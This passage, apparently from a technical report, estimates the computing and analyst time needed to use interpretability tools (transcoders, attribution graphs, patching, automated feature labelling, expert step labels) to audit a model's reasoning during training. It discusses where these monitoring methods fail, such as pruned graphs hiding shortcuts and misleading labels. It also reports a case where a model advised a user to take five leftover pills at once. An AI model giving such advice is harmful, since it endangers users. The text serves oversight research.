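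### Reusing a dictionary at the next checkpoint

A dictionary fits the activations of one checkpoint, and further training changes those activations. In 2024, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested dictionaries from base models on the chat models fine-tuned from them. The dictionaries still worked for most of the models, but the largest models had only about 7 billion parameters. A developer therefore cannot assume that an old dictionary fits a new checkpoint.

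The amount of change also varies during a training run. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the same instruction-following failures across successive checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think. The input attributions for these failures changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of fine-tuning, and only modestly during reinforcement learning. The team suggests this was partly because the reinforcement learning focused on multi-step reasoning instead of following instructions. A dictionary might go out of date faster on the skills that the current stage is training.

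A tester can check how well the old dictionary fits the new checkpoint by running the checkpoint on sample text and measuring the reconstruction error, which takes little compute. But a low average error is weak evidence that the dictionary can reveal a new shortcut. If the model learned the shortcut after the dictionary was made, the dictionary may have no feature for it, and a rare shortcut would barely change the average error.

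Training a new dictionary on 10 billion tokens at each of 50 checkpoints would take about 4% of the invented model's training compute with one transcoder per layer, and about 70% with cross-layer transcoders. Starting from the previous checkpoint's dictionary should reduce this, but the reduction would depend on how much the model had changed.

Circuits can go out of date too. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reviews earlier work that found fine-tuning can preserve what a circuit does while changing which attention heads do it. The tester would need to trace the prompt again after fine-tuning, even if the dictionary still fits the model.

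### Graphs built on neurons

Researchers can avoid training dictionaries by building the graph from the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They scored each neuron by its activation and gradient, much as other researchers score features. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about a hundred neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. They also traced how an 8-billion-parameter Llama model handled the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Small groups of neurons handled steps such as getting from the city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer.

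This method needs no dictionary, so it works on a new checkpoint immediately. But individual neurons still respond to unrelated patterns, which is why researchers started using dictionaries. Describing the neurons and interpreting the graph may therefore take more work, offsetting some of the saving in compute.

### From exact patching to gradients

After identifying features or neurons to trace, the tester needs to find which ones affected the output. The most direct method is patching, which compares two nearly identical prompts. A common test uses sentences such as "Then, Arthur and Ruby had a long argument, and afterwards Ruby said to", which should continue with "Arthur". The altered prompt replaces the second "Ruby" with a third name, so "Arthur" is no longer the clear continuation. The tester then reruns the original prompt, but gives one component the activation it had on the altered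 prompt. If this reduces the model's preference for "Arthur", the component contributed to that preference.

Testing each component takes a separate run, and so does testing each connection if the goal is to learn how the components work together. When Senthil Kumar treated attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks as components, GPT-2 small (about 0.1 billion parameters) had 2,041 connections and Qwen3-4B had 43,993. ACDC, a method that repeats such tests while removing connections, took 3.4 to 5.9 hours per run on the two models with the fewest connections, and Senthil Kumar did not try it on the rest.

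A gradient can estimate all these effects at once:

> estimated effect = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the altered prompt) × gradient of the answer's score

If a feature's activation falls from 3 to 1 and the score changes by 0.4 per unit of activation, the estimated effect is 0.8. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 4,188 active feature occurrences per prompt in Llama-3.2-1B, where an occurrence is one feature active at one token. Patching them one at a time takes 4,188 forward passes. The gradient method takes one forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass. Together these equal about four forward passes, roughly a thousandth of the computation.

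The measured saving was much smaller. On one A40 GPU, 2,000 prompts took about 200 hours with exact patching and 24 hours with gradients. Ranking features by activation size, which needs no gradients, also took about 24 hours, so most of that time probably went on steps other than computing gradients.

Gradient estimates are accurate enough for screening but not for final decisions. In one of Senthil Kumar's tests, on a GPT-2 graph with 325 connections, a refined version that averages several gradients, as integrated gradients does, had a rank correlation of 0.545 with the exact effects.

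Exact patching can also miss features that matter, because other features compensate when one is patched alone. Removing one of two identical cues from a prompt has the same problem. In Chen and colleagues' tests, only about 255 of the 4,188 active occurrences in Llama-3.2-1B changed the result when patched alone, as did 185 of 5,190 in Gemma-2-2B. The team therefore tests features near the cut-off together with a few of the highest-ranked ones, and favours those whose joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. On the name task, the best 50 occurrences by this measure preserved the model's output about as well as 75 chosen by gradient alone.

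### Replacing patching with regression

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method for finding circuits without patching or backward passes. It records activations from ordinary forward passes and uses regression to predict later components from earlier ones, with a penalty that pushes weak connections to zero.

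On 17 tasks in small artificial transformers with known circuits, it took an average of 16.3 seconds and produced an average of 3.16 wrong or missing connections. Edge attribution patching, a gradient method, took 33.7 seconds and averaged 3.61 of these errors. A version with integrated gradients took 49.1 seconds and averaged 2.98.

The team also used regression to find a shortcut in a classifier based on Gemma-2-9B. The classifier had learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. Regression ranked its features in 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a patching method. These times exclude the time a person spent deciding which features represented gender. Switching those features off raised accuracy on a balanced test from 70.8% to 81.5%. The experiment ranked features in only one layer, so it does not show that the same time saving applies to a full circuit.

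Regression detects features that occur together, whether or not one influences the other. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst, probably because the same sentences often contained both. Regression also produces one circuit for a whole set of prompts. The team can reweight it by the activations on a particular prompt, but a tester who wants to know how the model reached one answer would still need to confirm the result by patching.

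### Long prompts

Most of these measurements used prompts of a sentence or two, while a training episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens. Tan and colleagues built graphs for failures on GAIA2, a test of AI agents with prompts averaging 12,374 tokens. They used Qwen3-4B and did not train a dictionary. At that length, the model produces about 450,000 hidden states, one for each token at each layer, each containing 2,560 numbers.

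Their method first treats each hidden state as a single unit and traces how much it contributed to the model's choice of a wrong token over a correct one. It drops units with little influence and batches many backward calculations together to use the GPU more efficiently. The tester can then examine individual neurons within the important parts of the graph. The team has systematically tested only the first, coarser stage, on models below 8 billion parameters.

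This analysis suited only failures where the team could find a single token at which the answer went wrong and an alternative that would have corrected it. These made up 17% of the 300 GAIA2 failures and 41% of the 91 failures in mathematics. For GAIA2, input attribution alone explained most of the suitable cases, so a tester could often skip the graph. In mathematics, many failures remained unexplained even with a graph. If a model gets a digit wrong when raising 1.0175 to the 20th power, the cause may lie in individual neurons that the coarse graph groups together.

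### Pruning and the behaviour that survives

A graph with thousands of features is too large to read, so the program keeps only the most influential ones. To find out how much of the model's behaviour they account for, Chen and colleagues use this measure:

> faithfulness = (score with only the kept features − score with none) ÷ (full model's score − score with none)

The score is how much more strongly the model predicts the right name than the wrong one. A faithfulness of 1 means the kept features reproduce this full difference, and 0 means they contribute nothing to it.

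Pruning can remove parts of the mechanism that a competent reader would expect to see. In the name task, a feature that responded to the "and" between two people's names stayed in the graph when the team kept 100 feature occurrences, but not when they kept 50. A shortcut with a modest effect could be removed in the same way, and the graph could still look sound.

Senthil Kumar's method, circuit condensation, instead trains the model to use a smaller circuit. Each round removes up to 30% of the weakest connections, then trains a small add-on network so that the remaining connections reproduce the original output. The program undoes the round if accuracy on the task or general language ability falls too far. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, the circuits were smaller than those from the best gradient method for unmodified models, averaging about an eighth of the size.

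The median run took 2.95 hours on one A100 GPU, with a range from 0.33 hours for GPT-2 to 17.5 for Qwen3-4B. For a GPT-2 circuit, this reduced exact patching from 1,280 passes to 350, and from 137 seconds to 38. Even at the shortest run time, a tester would have to repeat that analysis about 12 times to recover the time spent on the run. The method is more useful for tests whose computation grows faster than the circuit, such as testing every subset of its connections. A circuit with 13 connections has 8,192 subsets, few enough to test them all, while one with 400 has 2⁴⁰⁰.

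Condensation is poorly suited to checking a model in training, because it changes the model. The smaller circuits gave the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of test questions. Cases where the original model behaves unusually could be among the other 3.5%.

### Describing the features

A feature starts as a number, and someone has to work out what it responds to. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 forty text samples that strongly activated each feature and asked it to describe the feature. GPT-5 mini then tested the description, partly by writing new samples that should activate the feature. Together these steps cost about $0.0235 per feature at the prices of the time, and testing accounted for more than half of that.

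Describing all 4,188 active occurrences on one Llama-3.2-1B prompt would therefore cost about $98, compared with at most $2.35 for the top 100. The smaller bill also buys much less of the model's behaviour, as the results for the name task show:

| Occurrences kept | Maximum cost per prompt | Faithfulness, Llama-3.2-1B | Faithfulness, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.18 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 100 | $2.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
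| 200 | $4.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| 400 | $9.40 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 800 | $18.80 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

Keeping only 100 occurrences loses about two thirds of Llama's preference for the right name. Keeping 800 recovers most of it and takes less than a fifth of the full computation, but few people could follow a graph of that size. Gemma's results also vary widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.40 to 0.52 around the averages.

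The descriptions were less reliable for larger sets. On a task about completing Python documentation, the team scored each description by how well it could be used to write text that activates the feature. For Llama-3.2-1B, the average score fell from 0.77 with 50 occurrences per prompt to 0.64 with 100.

Reusing descriptions lowers the cost. Across 2,000 prompts, the top 100 feature occurrences in each prompt came from about 4,400 different features, which cost $103 to describe, or about five cents per prompt. Describing the whole dictionary would have cost about $12,300. However, the prompts all followed the same few sentence patterns with different names and objects. Prompts from a real training run would have fewer features in common.

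Golimblevskaia and colleagues measured the computing time for a more thorough analysis of Gemma-2-2B on an A100 GPU. Recording activations over 24 million tokens, a one-time step, took about 5 GPU-hours. Finding which earlier tokens and components activated each feature took 8 GPU-hours per 1,000 features. Studying each feature's effect on the next 5 output tokens added 4 hours, while studying its effect on the next 15 added about 12. At 8 GPU-hours per 1,000 features, analysing all 426,000 features in the model's transcoders would take around 3,400 GPU-hours.

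The same team developed a method for reading a feature's meaning from its weights, without a language model or a large set of text samples. It produced usable descriptions for 59% of features in GPT-2, but only 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the features it described respond to particular words. Features that depend on context still required the longer analysis, and a tester would often need those features to follow a model's reasoning.

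### The computing for a frontier model

The measurements so far come from models of at most 9 billion parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the invented model. Uddin and colleagues report circuits in models of up to 70 billion parameters, but their evidence is weak because, as they acknowledge, they validated circuits with the same kind of test they used to find them. Their argument that the search is fast doesn't show that it finds the right circuit. Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku is better evidence that circuit tracing can work on a commercial model.

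The table shows the estimated computing for 1,000-token prompts on the invented model with a cross-layer transcoder. The estimates assume 16 active features per token in each layer, roughly the density in Chen and colleagues' Llama prompts, for a total of about 1.3 million active occurrences. The graph includes only the top 5,000, each of which needs one backward pass through half the layers on average.

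| Step | FLOPs per prompt | Share of training compute for one million prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model and the dictionary | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.05% |
| Screen all active features with gradients | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 0.007% |
| Compute influences among the top 5,000 | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 4% |
| Patch every active feature exactly | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2,100% |

Computing a million graphs would take slightly more compute than a million KernelSHAP explanations. Exact patching on a million prompts would take about 21 times as much compute as training the model. Patching only the 100 highest-ranked features would take 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per prompt, so a million prompts would take 0.17% of the training compute.

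Describing all 9 million features at $0.0235 each would cost about $220,000. Doing this for new dictionaries at 50 checkpoints would cost $11 million, unless most of the old descriptions still applied. The more thorough analysis would take about 7 million A100-hours per dictionary if the time grew in proportion to the model's parameters, so a developer would have to restrict it to features in the pruned graphs.

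## Analyst hours per explained prompt

The computing produces an attribution graph, which shows the features behind one answer and which an analyst must then interpret. Researchers say this takes between ten minutes and a few hours per prompt, and most prompts do not yield a satisfying explanation.

### Reading the Dallas graph

The standard example is the prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To check whether Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" by first identifying the state as Texas, an analyst first finds out what each feature responds to. The interface shows passages that strongly activate the feature and the output tokens it makes more likely. A feature that activates on Texan place names and promotes "Texas" and "TX" is easy to label.

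Other features are misleading at first sight. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe one in the small model Gemma-2-2B. It activates on the word "is" in the Dallas prompt, but on other prompts it activates on whichever small word comes just before "capital", which suggests that it helps the model to write "capital" next. An analyst who saw only the Dallas prompt might take it for a detector of "is". The Gemma graph for this prompt has 1,182 features, and a published human annotation uses only 21 of them. Many of the rest do something obvious, but the analyst has to look at enough features to find the few that explain the answer.

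The analyst then merges related features into supernodes, groups treated as single concepts. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, these included "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Grouping takes judgement because a feature can have several meanings. For example, one Texas feature responds to Texas law and government, which have little to do with this question.

The connections between supernodes suggest that "Dallas" strengthens "Texas", "capital" strengthens "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together lead to "Austin". The graph describes a simplified copy of the model, so the analyst has to test this hypothesis on the model itself. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed one supernode at a time. With "Dallas" suppressed, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. With "say a capital" suppressed, the model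 wrote something other than a capital. The team had chosen its labels and groups before seeing these results, so it could not adjust the explanation to fit them.

Swapping Texas for California took more preparation because the team first had to find the California features. To do this, it traced a similar prompt about Oakland and repeated the reading and grouping, so one convincing test required two annotated graphs.

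Skipping the tests can lead to a wrong conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that researchers had trained to have odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features for these habits influenced the answer only weakly, and ordinary recipe features influenced it more. Yet suppressing the habit features changed the answer to "vegetables".

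### Where the hour figures come from

The published figures are practitioners' impressions, not the results of timed studies. Lindsey and colleagues write that, when the method works, a trained analyst can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, though validation can take longer. When Anthropic announced the research in March 2025, it gave a looser estimate of a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

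Later papers mostly repeat these numbers. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites Lindsey and colleagues as saying that fully annotating a graph can take one to two researcher-hours, but the original sentence was about how soon the picture becomes clear. Birardi and Paulo give about two hours for an experienced analyst, citing a video panel from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Two of the four panellists, Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, had worked on the Anthropic research. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues) refers to "hours of manual analysis by experts".

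| Estimate | Work it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | Spotting key mechanisms | Lindsey and colleagues |
| 1–2 hours | Seeing the overall picture, before validation | Lindsey and colleagues |
| A few hours | Understanding the circuits for a short prompt | Anthropic's announcement of the same research |
| 1–2 hours | Fully annotating a graph | Patel and colleagues, citing Lindsey and colleagues |
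| About 2 hours | Reading the graph for one prompt | Birardi and Paulo, citing the video panel |
| Hours | Getting a safety-relevant insight from a graph | Tan, Kabir and colleagues |

The agreement between these figures is weak evidence, since most of them come from the same few people, who were experts using tools they had built. A developer's new analysts would probably be slower, at least until they had learned an interface that Lindsey and colleagues describe as fairly complex.

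### Three failures for every success

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An analyst with that success rate works through three failures for each usable explanation:

> hours per usable explanation = hours on a success + 3 × hours on a failure

The total depends heavily on how soon the analyst gives up on a graph that yields no explanation. Lindsey and colleagues do not say how long they spent on such graphs, so the times in this table are assumptions.

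| Time on a success | Time on each failure | Hours per usable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1.5 |
| 2 hours | 30 minutes | 3.5 |
| 2 hours | 2 hours | 8 |
| 4 hours, including validation | 2 hours | 10 |

At these rates, one analyst would produce between 180 and 1,200 usable explanations a year. Analysts spending two hours on each of a million prompts would need about 1,100 person-years and would explain about 250,000 of the prompts. Computing the million graphs would take only about 4% of the hypothetical model's training compute.

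A tester who needs to know why the model gave one particular suspicious answer will usually end up without an explanation. Unlike a researcher looking for interesting examples, the tester can't drop a difficult prompt and try another.

When analysts don't find a mechanism, it can also be hard to tell whether the method failed or the mechanism is absent. In about half of the rhyming poems studied, the team found features for the rhyming word before Claude 3.5 Haiku had started the line, a sign that it was planning ahead. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the dictionary may have lacked the right features.

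Long outputs would take more analyst hours, because each graph explains a single output token. The choice of token is obvious for the Dallas prompt, but in a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, the analyst has to decide which tokens to explain and may need several graphs to follow one argument.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, uses a small experiment instead of having someone read feature examples. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five similar prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A program records where each feature activates on these prompts, then uses fixed rules to give the feature a role and a name.

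| Pattern across the prompts | Role | Example of a name |
|---|---|---|
| Peaks on the same word almost every time | Detects a word | Texas |
| Peaks on several related words | Represents a broader concept | Hopper |
| Peaks on small words such as "is", in later layers | Promotes the content word nearby | Say (Austin) |
| Activates across much of the text | Represents a relationship | (containing) related |

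The program groups features with the same role and name into supernodes. For the Dallas prompt, it put 458 of the 1,182 features into eight supernodes. Producing a graph and grouping its features takes 14 to 24 minutes on one L4 GPU, and this computing time replaces an analyst's reading time.

The automatic groups carried 53% of the prompt's influence on the answer, compared with 30% for the human annotation. Much of that difference could be because the program used more than twenty times as many features as the human annotator.

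A better test is whether the groups do what their names suggest. For each of the other 49 states, the team suppressed that state's features and strengthened the ones for Texas, to see whether the model would answer "Austin". It did for 40 states with the automatic groups for Texas and for 38 with the human ones. Strengthening the most influential features, regardless of their labels, worked for at most 6 states.

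The test was generous, because the team tried seven combinations of groups at various strengths and counted a success if any of them worked. Across all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, the success rate was 72.8% with this search and about 31% with a single standard setting. Random features reached 0.7%, even with several attempts and a search over strengths, so the labels carry information. But success fell to 41.7% for questions about company founders and 18.9% for questions about painters.

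Some failures came from labels that looked right. In one case, the team strengthened features labelled as the company behind Oculus headsets, hoping the model would name the founder, but it named a product, the Rift. The team thinks these features represented the company's products. An analyst who read only the label would have had no reason to doubt it.

### ADAG's attribution profiles

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automate the reading of the neuron graphs they had developed earlier. Passages that activate a neuron show where it responds, but not which earlier words caused the response or which later words it affects. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the nearest eight tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers.

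ADAG therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of scores:

> input attributionᵢ = xᵢ × ∂m/∂xᵢ
>
> output contributionⱼ = m × ∂yⱼ/∂m

Here *m* is the neuron's activation, *xᵢ* represents an input token and *yⱼ* is the score of a possible output token. The scores in the input and output lists are both versions of gradient times input. For a neuron that recognises Dallas and helps to produce "Austin", "Dallas" would score high in the input list and "Austin" would score high in the output list.

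The program then compares the profiles of every pair of neurons. If *a* is the similarity of their input lists and *b* that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero, their overall similarity is:

> similarity = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

Two neurons that respond to the same words but have different effects might score 0.9 for *a* and 0.1 for *b*. The formula gives 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5, which could place them in the same group. Neurons with similar inputs often push the output in opposite directions. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within ADAG's groups had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for a common simpler method. The program averages the similarities over many related prompts before forming the groups, and a researcher chooses the number of groups.

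One language model reads a group's profile and writes several candidate descriptions. A second model uses each description to predict the scores in the profile. The program keeps the description whose predictions correlate best with the real scores.

Arora and colleagues compared these descriptions with an expert's, using eight groups that people had made for the Dallas circuit. On input attributions, the average correlation was 0.774 for the language model and 0.779 for the expert. On output contributions, it was 0.812 for the language model and 0.648 for the expert. The language model had an advantage, because the program chose its best of 20 attempts using the same score that decided the result. Even so, it did much worse than the expert on input attributions for the "say Austin" group, the one closest to the answer, scoring 0.437 to the expert's 0.665.

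The team then ran the whole process on a case where the model had given dangerous advice. A user in a hurry complained about the model's "ridiculous" advice and mentioned five leftover pills, and the model suggested taking all five at once. The team traced more than 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. It then switched groups off or doubled their strength, generating 50 answers each time. With all groups left unchanged, 28% of the answers were harmful.

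| Automatic label | Harmful answers with the group off | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The label "pills safety redirect" fits the result well, since switching the group off made harmful answers three times as common. Two other labels suggest the opposite of what happened. Switching off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" made them twice as common. The team concluded that the group labeled "urgent medication reminders" probably helps the model follow instructions in general. ADAG was useful for finding groups that strongly affect the answer, but anyone who relied on the labels would have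 misunderstood several of those groups.

Tracing with ADAG is fast enough for large samples. It took about six hours on four GPUs to trace 10,000 addition problems, or roughly nine GPU-seconds each, not counting the time for descriptions. Because ADAG averages over related prompts, it suits a family of similar questions better than a single unusual episode from a training run.

### A language model as annotator

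Patel and colleagues use a simpler method. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five text examples and the output tokens the feature promotes. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches, merges similar supernodes, and drops irrelevant ones.

This costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40–80 features and $0.60 for one of about 585. The larger graph costs about a tenth of a cent per feature, less than a twentieth of what Chen and colleagues paid to describe and test one. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, $0.60 would buy about 20 seconds of an analyst's time.

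The annotator found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. It missed the relevant features in two others, and the pruned graph for the last one contained none. Suppressing the groups made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. The result is good, but the task was easy. The researchers knew which group should appear, and they had probably refined their instructions with such questions in mind, since the instructions mention neighbouring states and use "say California" as an example of a good label.

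The team also compared its automatic groups with human annotations of 15 graphs. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and picked which of ten features belonged to it. It was right 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size. This test may have favored the automatic groups, because the automatic annotator had formed them by comparing written descriptions of features, and the test used such descriptions too. People may have grouped features for reasons that the descriptions do not mention. When the test used passages of text instead, both kinds scored almost the same, 81.8% and 81.7%.

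The results on addition problems show how little such scores can mean. Earlier research had found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size of the result. But on about 200 problems, only 12 of the annotator's 1,885 labels named any arithmetic mechanism, and most named digits or other symbols in the prompt. These groups still scored 87% in the test with ten features, compared with 10% expected by chance. The scores show that the features in a group belong together, but the label may still reveal nothing about how the model got its answer. If a model copied a number from the user instead of calculating it, its labels could look much the same.

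The annotator also left more of the neuron graphs unexplained than of the dictionary feature graphs. On the 100 capital questions, it could place 60.2% of dictionary features in groups, but only 21.6% of neurons.

Patel and colleagues also tried using the annotator as a filter. They produced graphs for 1,000 unfinished Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5.4 rated each graph on five criteria. One criterion, whether the model's computation differed from what a knowledgeable person would expect, comes close to an explanation-based check. The team read the ten most promising graphs and found two of them interesting. In one, the model continued a passage about a highway that "begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the passage had not mentioned water, and the model went on to name a fork of the Flathead River. In the other, the model was completing the name of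 an Academy Award, and groups for several award categories were active at once.

Reading all 1,000 graphs at two hours each would take 2,000 hours, while reading ten takes 20. But neither of the interesting graphs showed faulty reasoning, and the experiment used only passages where the model's most likely next word was correct. The experiment therefore shows that a filter can find unusual graphs, but it doesn't measure how many shortcuts the filter would miss.

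### Checking an automated explanation

An automated explanation saves an analyst's time only if checking it is quicker than producing one by hand. The obvious check is to compare it with an explanation that experts have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* with an AI agent that ran its own experiments on six known circuits, averaging about 14 tool calls per component. The agent appeared competitive with the experts, but a simpler system that ran no experiments did about as well.

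The published explanations were not always reliable. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. They also found signs that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, had memorised at least one of the published circuits. The Dallas circuit has been public since March 2025, so success on that question may also reflect memorisation.

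Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided both problems by using 84 small models built from known programs. Their agent had to explain 163 components by forming a hypothesis about each one and testing it. The best version chose the right role from a list of five for 79% of the components, although always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44%. Written descriptions were harder, with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1. The strongest agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses but had trouble testing them, with incomplete plans, code that failed or questions left open. With GPT-5.4, only 52% of attempts to run code succeeded.

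Language models could grade these answers fairly well, in substantial agreement with human graders, but they had reference answers to compare against. Those aren't available for a frontier model in training, which leaves three checks.

A tester can check whether a group has the effect its label suggests by suppressing it or swapping it for another. Computers can do most of this work, and Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 swaps. The check works well when the expected result is obvious, as with Texas and California. For a chest X-ray question, someone with medical knowledge would have to design the swap and predict the result.

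Checking whether the explanation leaves out something important takes longer, because the analyst has to examine the features the program did not group. For a graph like the Dallas one, in which probe prompting left out 724 features, this could take as long as annotating the whole graph by hand. Even a full manual analysis might not be enough. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss the computation that matters for safety, so finding no problem is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

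A person also has to decide whether the explanation matches competent reasoning. That takes moments for a question about state capitals, but a medical or legal question needs an expert, who may not be able to read an attribution graph. Tan, Kabir and colleagues built a system that answers plain questions about a graph, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features. This could help such experts, but they would still need a way to check its answers.

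The average human time per explanation is then:

> hours per explanation = hours to check + share rejected × hours to redo by hand

None of the teams reports how long checking took, so the figures in this example are invented. If checking an explanation takes half an hour and analysts have to redo a quarter of the explanations at two hours each, the average is one hour per prompt, half the time of working by hand. If checking takes an hour and they redo half, the average is two hours and automation saves no time. Confirming the effect of a single group is probably much quicker than explaining a prompt from scratch, but confirming that an explanation is complete probably isn't.

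Analysts also need to check the filter itself. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, reading the ten selected graphs would take about 20 hours at two hours each. Reading a random 100 of the 990 rejected graphs, to see what the filter had missed, would take another 200 hours.

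## Expert labels for reasoning steps

Attributions and circuits show how a model reached an answer, but a check also needs an account of how a competent person would reach it, which only people who know the subject can supply. They usually provide highlights, which mark the parts of the input that justify the answer, or step labels, which record their judgment of each step in a reasoning trace.

### Highlighting the evidence

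For *MedPAIR*, Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) asked 36 physician trainees to answer exam questions about patients, then rate each sentence of the case description as highly relevant, of low relevance or irrelevant. The team compared the highly relevant sentences with those that input attributions ranked highest for three models. The overlap was 66% for Llama-70B, 56% for Qwen-14B and 45% for Qwen-72B. In one common mismatch, the attributions gave a high score to a superficial cue, such as an extreme laboratory value irrelevant to the question.

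The trainees took an average of 3.28 minutes per response, including the time to answer the question. Only 2,918 of their 6,224 responses were correct, and the team discarded the highlights from the rest. In total, the trainees spent about 340 hours, or almost 16 minutes for each of the 1,300 questions in the dataset.

The same team describes a check that uses highlights without any attributions. The tester deletes the sentences of little or no relevance, then asks the model again:

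> spurious rate = correct answers that turn wrong after the deletion ÷ all correct answers

This takes one extra run per question. A high rate suggests that the model relied on details a physician would ignore, although some answers may change only because the shortened text reads oddly.

Some models produce their own highlights. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human highlights, scores a model's highlights by how well they agree with the human ones and, separately, by whether the model relied on them. A model could score well on agreement even if the highlighted text played no part in its answer.

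Highlights add less to the cost if workers are already labelling the items. *ER-Test* (2022) paid online workers $0.25 per item to choose a label, $0.30 to highlight the evidence and $0.35 to do both. The researchers based these rates on advance estimates of the time needed, with a minimum of $16 an hour. Workers' highlights overlapped less when the workers also had to choose the label (0.66, compared with 0.78).

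### A short solution with one wrong step

Suppose a ward has 20 patients. Of these, 40% need 50 mg of a drug and the rest need 30 mg, and a model has to work out the total. The correct answer is 760 mg, but the model writes:

| Step | True in itself? | Useful towards the answer? | PRM800K label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 40% of 20 is 8, so 8 patients need 50 mg | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| 2. 50 mg is more than 30 mg | Yes | No | Neutral |
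| 3. The other 10 patients need 30 mg | No | No | Negative |
| 4. 8 × 50 + 10 × 30 = 700 | Yes | No | None |

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced the labels in the last column for its dataset, PRM800K. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution. Any other step is negative. For most of the project, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so step 4 has no label.

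Other datasets have different rules for steps like step 4. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) marks them as wrong because they depend on an earlier mistake. *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, does not automatically mark them as wrong. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires only the first error to be identified, so it doesn't need a rule for later steps. The trace above has one or two wrong steps depending on the rule, which makes error rates from different datasets hard to compare.

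People also seem to agree less about whether a step is useful than about whether it is true. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who approve of nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *MedPRMBench*, physicians agreed 84.7% of the time on whether a step contained an error, with a kappa of 0.69. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), physicians agreed 75.2% of the time on whether a diagnostic step was essential, optional or unnecessary, but the kappa was only 0.36, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but *PRO-Step* (2026) reports a similar gap. When a frontier model audited the paper's automatic labels, kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the question was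 whether the step added useful information.

This complicates explanation-based checks because many shortcuts start from a true statement. For example, "Option C is the longest" may be accurate, but the labeller has to decide that it should not affect the answer.

### The main datasets

PRM800K is the oldest of the large datasets. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions to competition mathematics problems. They used about 800,000 of the labels, after removing those from quality-control questions and from tasks that the labeller could not complete. Before the main phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, because one might have biased them towards a single method.

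To save labour, the team showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from its current reward model, because each one contained at least one error that the model had missed. In a smaller experiment, where a large model replaced the human labellers, this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

The released records include the time spent on each solution. In one of them, a labeller needed 4.6 minutes to find an error in the third step and rate some alternatives to it. If every solution had taken that long, the whole dataset would have required about 7,900 hours, or 4.4 person-years, though one record is a poor guide to the average.

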